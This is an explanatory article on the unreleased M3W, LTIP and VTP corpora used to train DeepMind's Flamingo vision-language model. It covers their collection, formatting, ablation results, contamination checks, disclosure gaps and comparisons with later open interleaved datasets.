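# M3W, LTIP and VTP: the unreleased training data of DeepMind's Flamingo

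## What are M3W, LTIP and VTP, and how did Flamingo use them?

M3W, LTIP and VTP are three collections of text, images and video that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gathered from the web to train its Flamingo model. M3W (MultiModal MassiveWeb) consists of webpages, with text and pictures in their original order. LTIP (Long Text & Image Pairs) pairs single images with captions, and VTP (Video & Text Pairs) does the same for short videos. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) describes all three, but DeepMind has not released any of them.

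Flamingo is a vision-language model that takes images or video together with text and produces text. In 2022, researchers usually adapted such models to a new task by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on thousands of labelled examples. Flamingo uses few-shot in-context learning instead. The user puts a few worked examples, called shots, into the prompt, and the model does the task on a new image with no change to its weights.

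Alayrac and colleagues show a prompt that starts with a photograph of a chinchilla and the text "This is a chinchilla. They are mainly found in Chile." Next is a photograph of a shiba with the text "This is a shiba. They are very popular in Japan." The prompt ends with a photograph of a flamingo and the words "This is", which the model continues with "a flamingo. They are found in the Caribbean and South America." The two examples set the pattern, without any instruction to name the animal and give its home. In another prompt, the examples are "pandas: 3" and "dogs: 2", and the model completes the third picture with "giraffes: 4". The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the cases illustrate the method but give little evidence of how often it works.

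A prompt like this is a sequence of several images with text between them. DeepMind built M3W from webpages because they contain such sequences, which a corpus of single captioned images does not. In DeepMind's experiments, leaving M3W out of training reduced performance more than leaving out the captioned images or the videos.

### The model, as far as the data needs it

Flamingo joins two networks that DeepMind had already trained. The first is a vision encoder, which turns an image into numerical features. DeepMind trained it alongside a text encoder to give matching images and texts similar representations, a method called contrastive training. The second, in the largest Flamingo, is Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind kept the weights of both networks fixed and trained new layers to connect them.

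A small module called the Perceiver Resampler reduces each image or video to 64 visual tokens. New cross-attention layers, inserted between the layers of the Chinchilla language model, let the model use those tokens. Each new layer multiplies its output by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. Flamingo therefore produces the same output as Chinchilla at the start of training, and the visual influence grows from there.

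The full model has 80 billion parameters, of which only about 10 billion are new. There are also versions with 3 and 9 billion parameters, built on smaller relatives of Chinchilla. Flamingo got its English and general knowledge from the existing language model, so the web corpora were needed to train the new layers to relate pictures to text. DeepMind also used LTIP, together with a fourth corpus called ALIGN, to train the vision encoder.

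### The four corpora

| Corpus | One item | Size | New with Flamingo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3W | A webpage with text and images in order | 43.3 million pages, 185 million images | Yes |
| LTIP | An image with a descriptive caption | 312 million pairs | Yes |
| VTP | A video of about 22 seconds with a caption | 27 million pairs | Yes |
| ALIGN | An image with its alt-text | 1.8 billion pairs | No |

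Google researchers had already built the ALIGN dataset for an earlier model of the same name. Its texts are alt-text, the short descriptions of images stored in a webpage's HTML, and they often describe the picture badly. The texts average 12.4 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 20.5 for the captions in LTIP, which DeepMind collected from a handful of sites with richer descriptions. DeepMind stressed in its announcement, *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 28 April 2022), that all the training data came from the web and that none of it was annotated for machine learning.

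Researchers call M3W interleaved data because text and images follow one another within a document. The other three corpora are paired data, in which each image or video comes with one caption.

### From a webpage to a training example

Take an invented page on mending a bicycle puncture, with a dozen short steps and a photograph between each step and the next. DeepMind's software reads the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that the HTML describes, to find where each photograph sits relative to the text. It then writes the page out as plain text. An image tag marks the place of each photograph, and a special end-of-chunk token goes in before every image and at the end of the page. Part of the result would look like this, with the special tokens in italics:

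> Let the rest of the air out. *end of chunk, image tag* Push the lever under the edge of the tyre. *end of chunk, image tag* The hole is usually close to the valve. *end of chunk, image tag* …

Each time a page comes up in training, the software picks a random window of 256 tokens from it and keeps at most the first five images in that window. It drops any others purely to save computation.

Most windows probably hold far fewer. M3W has 182 gigabytes of text, or about 4,200 bytes a page, which is very roughly a thousand tokens. The average page has just over four images. A 256-token window therefore covers about a quarter of a typical page and contains about one image, though some windows on picture-heavy pages will contain well over one. This makes it a little surprising that the finished model can use prompts with 32 images.

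Part of the explanation is that each text token in the new cross-attention layers attends directly to only one image, normally the last one before it. In the example, the sentence about the lever draws on the first photograph and the sentence about the valve on the second. Information from earlier images can reach later text only indirectly, through the language model's own attention to the words in between. Because each token's cross-attention covers only one image, it works in much the same way whether the sequence has five images or 32.

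Alayrac and colleagues tested this restriction in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure its effect. They ran their ablations on the 3-billion-parameter model with four shots and a shortened training schedule. They calculated an overall score by dividing the result on each of five benchmarks by the best published result of the time, then averaging the five ratios. The standard model scored 70.7%, and the score fell to 63.5% when text could attend to all previous images. Numbering the image tags so that the model could tell the pictures apart did not work as well when prompts contained more images than the training examples had.

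### Captions and prompts in the same format

The paired corpora need much less processing. Each example is an image tag, then the caption, then an end-of-chunk token, like one segment of a webpage. A video gets the same tag as an image. In training, the model receives eight frames from each video, one per second, which cover about a third of an average VTP clip.

DeepMind added a space in front of half the captions, chosen at random, because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often gives a word a different token when a space comes before it. DeepMind reported that this substantially improved performance across tasks.

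A few-shot prompt consists of several of these segments in a row. Each shot has an image tag, an answer and an end-of-chunk token, and the tag for the query image follows the last shot. The prompt has the form of a short webpage that breaks off after its last picture. The model continues the page, and the evaluation software stops reading at the first end-of-chunk token. For questions, the text of each shot has the form "Question: … Answer: …"; for captions, it starts with "Output:".

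Because the format resembled a webpage, the model occasionally failed to produce the end-of-chunk token after training on some combinations of corpora, and kept writing further prompts of the same kind. The researchers cut off this extra text before scoring. The format also carried over to video. VTP contains only single clips, so Flamingo never trained on documents with several videos, but it can still handle prompts that contain more than one.

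### Does the text describe the image before it or after it?

In a prompt the image always comes before its text, but on a webpage it can come before or after. Alayrac and colleagues give the example of a page about two pets. One author might write "This is my dog!" above the dog's photograph and "This is my cat!" above the cat's. Another might put each photograph first, with "That was my dog!" or "That was my cat!" underneath. If text always attends to the previous image, each sentence on the second page is matched with the right photograph, but on the first page the sentence about the cat is matched with the photograph of the dog.

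There is no general way to tell which kind of page the software is processing. DeepMind assumed that the relevant image is either the last one before the text or the first one after it. Each time a page comes up in training, all its text attends to the previous image with probability 1/2 and to the next image otherwise. On pages as tidy as these two, this matches text to the wrong image about half the time.

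The random choice had a small measured benefit. The overall score was 70.7% with the random choice, 69.6% when always using the previous image, and 70.4% when always using the next. The random choice helped mainly on captions. On COCO, a captioning benchmark, it reached a CIDEr of 86.5, against 85.0 for "always previous" and 81.3 for "always next". (CIDEr measures overlap with human captions and can exceed 100.) On two of the three question-answering benchmarks, "always next" did slightly better than the random choice.

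In an earlier version of the paper, the average also included two classification benchmarks, and the two fixed rules ranked in the opposite order, with 67.8% for "previous" and 67.6% for "next", against 68.4% for the random choice. The random choice scored highest in both versions, but the gaps are narrow and the researchers did not repeat their training runs or report error bars, so this is weak evidence that it matters much. One likely reason for the narrow gaps is that the three paired corpora always put the image first, so even a model that used "always next" on M3W also trained on many examples in the order that prompts use.

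### The training objective

Flamingo trains on all four corpora together by predicting the next text token. The quantity it minimises is

$$1.0\,C_{\text{M3W}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{ALIGN}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{LTIP}} + 0.03\,C_{\text{VTP}}$$

Each $C$ is the average, over the examples in one corpus, of

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, v_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the text token at position $t$ and $v_t$ stands for the images or videos that precede it. This sum is large when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. The numbers in front of the four terms are weights, which set how much each corpus counts. Alayrac and colleagues call the tuning of these weights key to performance.

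Each training update takes a batch from every corpus, computes the gradient for each (the direction in which to change the network's parameters), multiplies it by that corpus's weight and adds the four results together. Alternating between corpora, with a separate update for each, lowered the overall score from 70.7% to 62.9%, a much larger effect than the choice between previous and next image.

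The weights are only part of what decides a corpus's influence, because the batches also differ in size. For the ablation runs, which made 250,000 updates, the batch sizes imply the following:

| Corpus | Weight | Examples per update | Examples in the whole run | Relative to corpus size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3W | 1.0 | 256 | 64 million | 1.5 times |
| ALIGN | 0.2 | 512 | 128 million | 0.07 times |
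| LTIP | 0.2 | 512 | 128 million | 0.4 times |
| VTP | 0.03 | 64 | 16 million | 0.6 times |

ALIGN is by far the largest corpus, but these runs used at most 7% of it. They went through M3W about one and a half times, sampling a new random window each time they used a document. The final models trained for longer and with larger batches, so they processed more data from every dataset.

### The result in 2022

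With 32 examples in the prompt, the 80-billion-parameter Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned models of the time on 6 of 16 tasks. A caption in the paper gives the number as seven, but the scores support six:

| Benchmark | Task | Flamingo, 32 shots | Best fine-tuned model | Its task-specific examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | Questions about images that need outside knowledge | 57.8 | 54.4 | 10,000 |
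| Flickr30K | Image captions | 75.4 | 67.4 | 30,000 |
| MSVDQA | Questions about video | 52.3 | 47.9 | 27,000 |
| iVQA | Questions about video | 45.3 | 35.4 | 6,000 |
| STAR | Multiple-choice questions about video | 42.2 | 36.7 | 46,000 |
| NextQA | Questions about cause and time in video | 33.5 | 25.2 | 38,000 |

Two of the six, OKVQA and MSVDQA, were among the five benchmarks that DeepMind used to make design decisions, so those scores may overstate the model's ability. On some of the most heavily studied benchmarks, Flamingo scored well below the fine-tuned models. It scored 113.8 against 143.3 on COCO captions, and 67.6 against 80.2 on VQAv2, a standard test of questions about images. One of the 16 tasks had no fine-tuned result to compare against, so the count is six out of 15.

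These scores were records in April 2022. They still matter mainly as a target for people without DeepMind's data. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes an open replication whose models averaged between 80 and 89% of the corresponding Flamingo scores on seven datasets.

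## How were the corpora built, and what has DeepMind not disclosed?

Alayrac and colleagues describe how they collected M3W in two paragraphs of an appendix, which give the order of the steps but not enough detail to repeat them. They describe LTIP and VTP even more briefly and do not name the websites the data came from.

### Collecting M3W

DeepMind modelled the process on MassiveWeb, a text-only corpus of webpages that it had built for an earlier language model, Gopher. The team gathered M3W over several months in 2021 and accepted pages of any age. It went through these steps:

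1. Remove pages that are not in English, and pages that DeepMind's internal filters identify as explicit. The filters cover images, videos and text.
2. Run a custom scraper on the remaining pages. It extracts the main text, much as for MassiveWeb, together with any images "at the same level in the HTML tree". Discard pages that yield no images.
3. Apply rules of thumb that remove low-quality text and reduce repetition.
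4. Remove images less than 64 pixels wide or high, images more than three times as long in one direction as in the other, and clearly worthless images, such as those of a single colour. Discard pages that have no images left.

On the invented bicycle page from the previous section, photographs of the tyre would normally pass the image rules. A 32-pixel icon would be too small. A banner advertisement of 728 by 90 pixels is large enough, but it would be removed because it is about eight times as wide as it is high. An advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels, another common format, would pass both rules. Only the scraper could exclude it, if it was in a different part of the page from the text.

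Which images the scraper collects therefore depends on what "the same level" means. HTML nests elements inside one another. If the scraper takes only images directly beside an article's paragraphs, it will skip those in a sidebar. But many sites wrap each photograph in its own element, often with a caption, which puts the image one level below the paragraphs. Alayrac and colleagues do not explain whether the scraper keeps such images, and DeepMind has not released the code. Two teams could follow the description faithfully and collect quite different images from the same page.

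The text rules are vaguer. Alayrac and colleagues describe them only as similar to those for MassiveWeb, and give no thresholds.

The final total of 43.3 million pages partly reflects DeepMind's decision to take a random sample of documents. DeepMind did not report the size of the full set or how many pages each filter rejected. The researchers also note "significant redundancy at the sub-document level", presumably meaning that the same passages or pictures recur on different pages. They considered an up-to-date version relatively cheap to collect, but they already had the scraper and the filters.

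M3W stores compressed images rather than links, so releasing it as it stands would mean redistributing 185 million images, most of which presumably belong to other people. Releasing a list of page URLs instead would avoid this, but DeepMind has not done so.

### Collecting LTIP and VTP

DeepMind built the two paired corpora by crawling fewer than ten websites, which it chose for their rich descriptions of images. Alayrac and colleagues give an average caption length for LTIP but not for VTP.

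The source websites must be very large. Even if nine of them supplied images, LTIP's 312 million pairs would average almost 35 million per site. VTP's 27 million clips, at about 22 seconds each, add up to roughly 165,000 hours of video, or nearly 19 years. Alayrac and colleagues rule out only YouTube and Flickr as sources, and only for VTP's clips.

DeepMind also used software to remove dates and locations from the captions when they were "not relevant to the training objective". A photograph captioned "Woman repairing a bicycle tyre, Leeds, 14 May 2019" is unlikely to reveal the city or the day, so a model trained on many such captions may learn to make up places and dates. But in a caption such as "The Eiffel Tower, Paris", the place is useful. DeepMind did not explain how the software told the two cases apart.

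### Did the training data contain test images?

If a test photograph also appears in the training data, a model may do well on it from memory. DeepMind used an internal tool to look for such overlaps. The tool uses a trained visual encoder, which gives near-identical images similar features, and then runs a fast approximate search for the training images whose features are closest to those of a benchmark image.

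The team treated the corpora differently:

| Corpus | What DeepMind did |
|---|---|
| LTIP and ALIGN | Removed duplicates of images in ImageNet, COCO, OK-VQA, VQAv2, Flickr30K and VisDial |
| M3W | Counted duplicates from the same six benchmarks, but did not remove them |
| VTP | No check, according to the more detailed of two accounts |

The image benchmarks VizWiz, HatefulMemes and TextVQA are missing from the table because DeepMind evaluated Flamingo on them only after training it, and so had not checked the training data for them. Alayrac and colleagues believe this made no difference. People took the VizWiz photographs with a particular mobile app, and researchers created the HatefulMemes images, so neither set is likely to appear in a web crawl. For TextVQA they note only that the images come from Open Images, which is a weaker reason because Open Images is itself a collection of photographs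 from the web.

The team assumed that M3W's full webpages were unlikely to contain benchmark images, then checked. Among the 185 million images, it found 1,314 possible duplicates of validation and test images, or about seven per million, of which 125 were exact. The share of each test set matters more. If all 125 exact copies came from one benchmark, they would be negligible in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images but a real problem in the standard Flickr30K test set of 1,000. Alayrac and colleagues do not break the count down by benchmark. The effect is probably small, though, because a page that shows a COCO photograph is unlikely to include the benchmark's caption or question with it.

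The researchers contradict themselves about whether they deduplicated VTP. In Appendix A.3.3, on collection, they write that they deduplicated LTIP and VTP "against all our benchmarks". In Appendix A.3.4, on deduplication, they write that they did not deduplicate VTP, because their internet-sourced video benchmarks all came from YouTube or Flickr. The second account is more specific and gives a reason, so it is probably correct. The first version of the paper, from April 2022, contains the same contradiction.

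Using different websites makes overlap less likely, but people often post the same clip in several places, and comparing sources cannot detect that. Four of the six tasks on which Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned models involved answering questions about video, so a check for duplicate clips would have been useful.

### The datasheets and the checklist

DeepMind published a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's contents, origin and uses, for each new corpus. It also completed the author checklist for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared. In these documents, DeepMind says that it will not distribute the corpora to third parties, has not made the preprocessing software available, and carried out no ethical review of the collection. On the checklist, it says it is withholding the code and data because they are "proprietary".

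The researchers tried to filter explicit material out of M3W, but not offensive, insulting or threatening content, and they say they expect the corpus to contain some. For LTIP and VTP, they relied on choosing websites carefully, and they acknowledge that some offensive items may remain.

DeepMind's answers on personal information are less consistent. In Flamingo's model card, a similar form for the finished model, DeepMind writes that the training data probably includes personal information. On the checklist, it refers readers to the datasheets for this question, but the datasheets have no entry on it. The nearest entry is about confidential data, where DeepMind answered "No" for all three corpora, a confident answer given that software collected the 43 million webpages in M3W.

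DeepMind's answer on consent is the weakest. The checklist includes a question on whether the authors discussed how they obtained consent from the people whose data they used. DeepMind answered "Yes", added that it had scraped the data automatically from millions of webpages, and again referred readers to the datasheets, but none of the three datasheets has an entry on consent. Presumably nobody asked for consent, since there is no practical way to ask the people behind millions of pages.

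DeepMind marked the question about licences "N/A" because, it said, the existing assets it used were earlier work that it had cited. It listed the licences of the pictures in the paper's figures, but published nothing similar for the hundreds of millions of images in the corpora.

Taken together, the paper and its appendices leave an outsider with the following:

| | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
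| Origin of M3W | A random sample of English pages, collected in 2021 | Page addresses, domains, size of the full set |
| Filtering of M3W | Order of the steps; size and shape limits for images | Scraper code, text thresholds, explicit-content filters |
| Origin of LTIP and VTP | Fewer than ten websites | Names of the sites, share from each, any agreements with them |
| Editing of captions | Removal of some dates and locations | The rules for removing them |
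| Rights | No information | Licences for text, images and videos; any consent |

DeepMind's most important omission is perhaps the short list of source websites. Without it, nobody outside DeepMind can read the sites' terms of use, look at typical captions, or judge which subjects the corpora cover well. DeepMind describes both LTIP and VTP as samples from larger sets, but under "sampling strategy" it wrote "N.A."

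DeepMind also decided not to release Flamingo, so outside researchers cannot test the model for signs that it was trained on particular items. Such tests can sometimes reveal part of a model's training data.

Later surveys add little. Fields and Kennington (2023), in *Vision Language Transformers*, list Flamingo's image-text and video-text sets under proprietary datasets. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Generalist Model*, describe all three corpora in a paragraph that contains no details beyond those in the Flamingo paper.

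### Reuse inside DeepMind

In each datasheet, DeepMind stated that the dataset "has only been used to train the models in this paper". This was wrong for M3W and LTIP by the time the final version of the Flamingo paper came out in November 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) had already described Gato, another DeepMind model trained on both datasets. Gato is a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that can play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Oriol Vinyals is an author of both papers, so most likely nobody updated the datasheets.

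M3W and LTIP were a small part of Gato's training data, supplying 4% and 0.67% of the sequences respectively. About 85% came from recordings of games, robots and other control tasks. Gato's training run had a million updates with 512 sequences each, so about 20 million sequences came from M3W and 3.4 million from LTIP. Each sequence was 1,024 tokens long. Gato's sequences are not directly comparable with Flamingo's 256-token windows, because they also include the images, cut into small patches.

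The proportions depended little on dataset size. M3W's share was six times that of ALIGN, although ALIGN has about 40 times as many items. LTIP had the same share as a public set of COCO captions with only 120,000 pairs. Reed and colleagues say they manually gave extra weight to some larger and higher-quality datasets.

DeepMind was still using the paired corpora at the end of 2023, by which time it had become Google DeepMind. Papalampidi, Koppula and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Recipe for Contrastively Pre-training Video-First Encoders Beyond 16 Frames*, used LTIP and VTP to develop a model for longer videos. As part of that work, they trained the same small video model from scratch on one dataset at a time. They then tested how often it could pick the right video for a caption, with no further training on the benchmark. These are the percentages for four of the datasets, with the sizes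 that the researchers list:

| Training data | Items | MSR-VTT | VATEX | YouCook2 | ActivityNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 1 billion images | 24.1 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| LTIP | 324 million images | 27.4 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| VTP | 27 million videos | 23.2 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| HowTo100M clips | 100 million videos | 14.3 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

LTIP did better than the much larger ALIGN on all four benchmarks. VTP beat HowTo100M, a public collection of instructional YouTube videos, on every benchmark except YouCook2, which consists of cooking videos similar to HowTo100M's content. Papalampidi and colleagues conclude that size alone was not a key factor. All the scores are low in absolute terms, and the benchmarks test matching videos to captions, which is a different skill from learning a task from a few examples.

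The researchers also use LTIP and VTP to compare images with videos as training data, reasoning that the two corpora are similar in domain and quality and that DeepMind collected them "in a similar way". They find that MSR-VTT benefits more from the larger set of images, while VATEX benefits more from video. The VATEX result is firmer. When the model instead had to pick the right caption for a video, training on VTP gave a score of 15.3 on VATEX, against 5.3 for LTIP, but the two were almost level on MSR-VTT, at 21.3 and 21.0.

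Their figure of 324 million pairs for LTIP is 12 million higher than the datasheet's, and they do not explain the difference. DeepMind may have added to the corpus, or the researchers may have counted it before duplicates were removed. The figure could also be imprecise, since they list ALIGN at 1 billion pairs, while Alayrac and colleagues put it at 1.8 billion.

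## How much did each corpus contribute to few-shot learning?

DeepMind estimated what its corpora contributed by retraining the smallest Flamingo without some of the data. Removing M3W reduced performance the most, though most of that drop was in captioning. DeepMind did not test LTIP's contribution to few-shot learning separately from ALIGN's.

### Training without one kind of data

Alayrac and colleagues used the same small model and four-shot prompts as in their other ablations. COCO and VATEX test captioning, and the other three benchmarks test question answering. VATEX and MSVDQA use videos.

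| Training data | Overall | COCO | VATEX | OKVQA | VQAv2 | MSVDQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four corpora | 70.7 | 86.5 | 53.4 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 |
| Without VTP | 67.3 | 84.2 | 46.0 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 34.5 |
| LAION-400M in place of ALIGN and LTIP | 66.4 | 79.5 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 53.5 | 33.9 |
| Without ALIGN and LTIP | 60.9 | 66.3 | 41.6 | 39.2 | 51.6 | 32.0 |
| Without M3W | 53.4 | 54.1 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 52.7 | 31.4 |

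The Flamingo paper describes the loss from removing M3W as more than 17%, but the overall score fell by 17.3 points from 70.7, or about 24%. Removing both ALIGN and LTIP lowered the score by 9.8 points (14%), and removing VTP lowered it by 3.4 points (5%).

Without M3W, the COCO score fell by more than a third and the VATEX score by more than half. These two benchmarks account for about 72% of the drop in the overall score. Removing M3W lowered scores on the three question-answering benchmarks by an average of 4.5 points, not much more than the 3.8 points lost without ALIGN and LTIP. On VQAv2, removing ALIGN and LTIP lowered the score more than removing M3W did.

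Removing webpages hurt captioning badly even though the model still trained on more than 250 million captions. It received those captions one at a time, so it had never processed a sequence with more than one image, and a four-shot prompt contains five. CIDEr also rewards captions in the benchmark's style, so a model that doesn't pick up that style from the examples scores much lower. Answers to questions, by contrast, are usually only a word or two, and the language model can probably guess some of them without the image.

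Zero-shot scores would help to check this explanation. If M3W mainly taught the model to use examples, a model trained without it should do almost as well as the standard one when the prompt has no examples, and fall behind as examples are added. DeepMind published only four-shot scores for these runs. Training on M3W improved those scores, but part of the improvement could come from a better general understanding of images.

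Removing VTP lowered the VATEX score most, by 7.4 points. The OKVQA score rose slightly without VTP, probably by chance. DeepMind used 1,024 questions for each question-answering test, so the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points.

### Other reasons for the losses

Removing a corpus may also change how much the model trains on the others. Alayrac and colleagues gave each ablation run a million gradient steps, which makes 250,000 updates with four corpora because each update combines one gradient from each corpus. They do not say whether runs with fewer corpora kept to a million steps or to 250,000 updates. If the runs kept to a million steps, the model trained without ALIGN and LTIP received 500,000 updates and went through M3W about three times instead of one and a half. If they kept to 250,000 updates, that model trained on less data.

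The amount of text is a bigger problem for the M3W result. M3W supplied only 19% of the training examples, but the average caption in ALIGN or LTIP is less than a tenth as long as a full M3W window. If most windows were full, M3W supplied nearly 80% of the text. The model without M3W may have done badly partly because it had much less text to learn from, regardless of how the images were ordered.

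LAION-400M is a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. Using it in place of ALIGN and LTIP recovered a little over half of what the model lost without any image-text pairs. DeepMind's own pairs still had some influence, because DeepMind had trained the vision encoder on them. When the researchers also replaced the encoder with CLIP, a public one from OpenAI, the choice of pairs no longer affected the overall score, which was 64.9 with either LAION-400M or ALIGN and LTIP. Perhaps DeepMind's encoder works best on the kind of images it was trained on.

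The runs with CLIP also give a second estimate of what M3W and VTP add. A model trained on LAION-400M alone scored 54.7, and adding M3W and VTP raised this to 64.9. This 10.2-point gain from two corpora is well below the 17.3 points that M3W alone contributed in the main ablation. More surprisingly, the model trained only on LAION-400M slightly outscored the one trained on ALIGN, LTIP and VTP with DeepMind's stronger encoder, which scored 53.4. Extra updates could explain this, since a million steps on a single dataset would make a million updates.

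On the NeurIPS checklist, DeepMind said its runs did not vary enough to justify repeating them, but it published no measure of the variation. Chance is unlikely to explain a loss of 17.3 or 9.8 points, but it could more easily explain the 3.4 points for VTP and the 4.3 points for the switch to LAION-400M. M3W was probably the most valuable corpus for this model, but the size of its contribution depends heavily on the encoder, the other data and the length of training.

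### LTIP against ALIGN

DeepMind did compare LTIP with ALIGN directly, but as training data for a vision encoder. The researchers trained a small encoder with the contrastive method on each dataset alone, and on both together. They then measured how often it chose the right category for an ImageNet photograph, the right caption for a COCO image, and the right COCO image for a caption. The results are percentages:

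| Training data | ImageNet category | Caption for an image | Image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 35.2 | 32.2 | 23.7 |
| LTIP | 40.8 | 38.6 | 31.1 |
| Both, merged batches | 38.6 | 36.9 | 15.2 |
| Both, alternating batches | 41.2 | 40.1 | 29.2 |
| Both, gradients added together | 45.6 | 42.3 | 31.5 |

LTIP did better than ALIGN on every measure, although ALIGN is nearly six times as large. Each run processed about 2 billion examples, enough to go through LTIP more than six times and ALIGN just over once, so the model trained on ALIGN had the advantage of almost entirely fresh data. Papalampidi and colleagues later compared the two as training data for a video model, and LTIP did better there too.

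A better encoder helps few-shot learning. Replacing Flamingo's encoder with a smaller one from the same family lowered the overall score by 8.0 points, and replacing it with CLIP lowered it by 5.8. LTIP probably contributed by improving the encoder, but DeepMind did not report results for a Flamingo whose encoder was trained on ALIGN alone.

### Why adding gradients worked best

The last three rows of the table differ only in how the researchers combined the datasets. Gradient accumulation worked best, and they also used it to train Flamingo. It makes a single update from the combined gradients. Merging puts examples from both datasets into the same batch.

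Gradient accumulation performed better than alternation, even though it updates the parameters only half as often for the same number of gradient calculations. With alternation, each update is based on only one dataset and may partly undo the previous one. An update based on both datasets balances the two and has a less noisy direction.

Merging probably failed for a reason specific to contrastive training, in which the encoder learns to tell an image's caption from the other captions in the batch. If half of the captions are short alt-texts and half are long descriptions, the encoder can rule out many by style, using little information from the image. This would explain why the merged model scored only 15.2% at finding the image for a caption, against 31.1% for LTIP alone.

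DeepMind did not report a test of merging the datasets for Flamingo itself, where this problem would not arise. Alternating between datasets lowered Flamingo's score by 7.8 points, more than twice the loss from removing VTP, so a team with the same corpora but a different training method could have got clearly worse results.

### Webpages against captions in later experiments

The paper that introduced MMC4, an open corpus of interleaved webpages, later tested whether such data helps. It compared two versions of a 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo model, one trained only on captioned images and the other also on webpages. With four or eight examples in the prompt, the version trained on webpages scored 20 to 30 CIDEr points higher on COCO, similar to the 32 points that Flamingo lost without M3W. The version trained only on captioned images got worse when the number of examples rose from four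 to eight.

A larger experiment gave a different result for captions. The OBELICS paper, which introduced another open corpus of webpages, compared 9-billion-parameter models trained on captioned images, webpages, or a mixture of both. All the training sequences had the same number of tokens. Given four examples, the webpage-trained model did better on average than the caption-trained model, and it reached the same level with about a tenth as many images. Its advantage was clearest in question answering, where the caption-trained model slowly got worse during training. But the caption-trained model was slightly better at captioning, classifying images and reading text in them. The mixture gave the best results for a given amount of training.

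Interleaved data helped captioning most in Flamingo, but it helped question answering most in the OBELICS experiment. A likely reason is that the OBELICS team packed several images and their captions into each training sequence, so each sequence looked much like a few-shot captioning prompt, while DeepMind trained on each caption separately. A model can apparently learn to handle a series of captioned images from packed captions, without webpages. If so, DeepMind might have obtained much of M3W's benefit for captioning by packing the captions it already had, but it published no ablation that tests this.

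The OBELICS experiment also partly addresses the objection about the amount of text, because its sequences were equally long for both kinds of data and webpages still gave better results on average.

Finished models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested seven existing models on captioning. Those trained on interleaved data mostly improved with more examples in the prompt, though one stayed level. Those trained on paired data got worse, and LLaVA v1.5's score dropped to zero with eight or more examples.

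The models differed in many other ways. The researchers counted 150,000 training items for LLaVA v1.5 and 2.1 billion for OpenFlamingo. All the models trained on pairs had also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests. Dos Santos and colleagues found that instruction tuning can itself weaken few-shot learning. Idefics2, an open model trained on interleaved data, scored about 20 CIDEr points lower after instruction tuning than before.

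The quality of the webpages matters as well. In Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, the researchers trained a model on equal amounts of captions and OBELICS webpages. They then kept the captions the same but used only the 15% of webpages that their software rated highest. These are the average scores on five question-answering benchmarks:

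| Examples in the prompt | All webpages | Best 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1 | 28.4 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 47.4 | 50.2 |

The improvement was largest with no examples, so better webpages do more than teach a model to use examples. The lack of zero-shot scores in DeepMind's ablation therefore matters more. The selected pages were also about twice as long as the average page and had more images, which could explain some of the gain.

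But interleaving text and images does not always help. In *Caption First, VQA Second*, Zou, Ge and colleagues (2026) replaced the captions and question-answer pairs in their training data with long texts about groups of three or more related images. The average score on nine image benchmarks fell from 0.593 to 0.572. Removing the question-answer pairs does not seem to be the cause, since another version without them scored 0.592 when trained on captions that compared two images. Zou and colleagues suggest that the long texts matched the images less precisely. A language model wrote those texts, and the researchers did not test few-shot learning, so the result is weak evidence about webpages like those in M3W.

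### What do the examples in a prompt teach?

In the earlier prompt with "pandas: 3" and "dogs: 2", the text alone shows the format, which is an animal's name, a colon and a number. A model that can already recognise and count animals only needs to learn this format to answer "giraffes: 4". If the numbers counted only the animals lying down, the model would have to compare the numbers with the pictures to work out the rule, which would be closer to learning a new task.

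Alayrac and colleagues suspect that Flamingo mostly uses examples to recognise a task it learned in training, which earlier work on language models called "task location". This would explain why performance levels off quickly beyond 32 examples, since a handful is enough to identify the task.

The benchmark scores fit this idea fairly well. When the number of examples rose from four to 32, the 80-billion-parameter model's score rose from 103.2 to 113.8 on COCO, where more examples can better show the expected style. On OKVQA, its score rose only from 57.4 to 57.8. Examples about other pictures cannot supply much of the outside knowledge that a new question needs.

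Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompts also contain some information about format, since for most tasks they include two example answers without their images. With only one example, the model's answer tended to be too similar to it, and more than two helped only marginally. On COCO, the 80-billion-parameter model scored 84.3 with two text-only examples and 103.2 with four complete ones. Because extra text adds little, most of this gain probably came from including the images. They could help because of what they show, or just because they give the prompt the familiar alternation of images and text.

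An experiment by dos Santos and colleagues distinguishes between these two possibilities for open models. They replaced the example images with black rectangles but kept the captions, and most models did about as well as before. When they removed the images entirely, the version of Idefics2 without instruction tuning did much worse, especially with few examples. That model seems to need an image in each position but to make little use of what the image shows. OpenFlamingo did about equally well with the real images, black rectangles or no images.

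The test may understate how much models can learn from pictures. The researchers chose examples whose images resembled the query image, so the examples' captions often nearly described the query image too, and a model could do well by borrowing from them. DeepMind normally chose Flamingo's examples at random, which makes such borrowing less useful.

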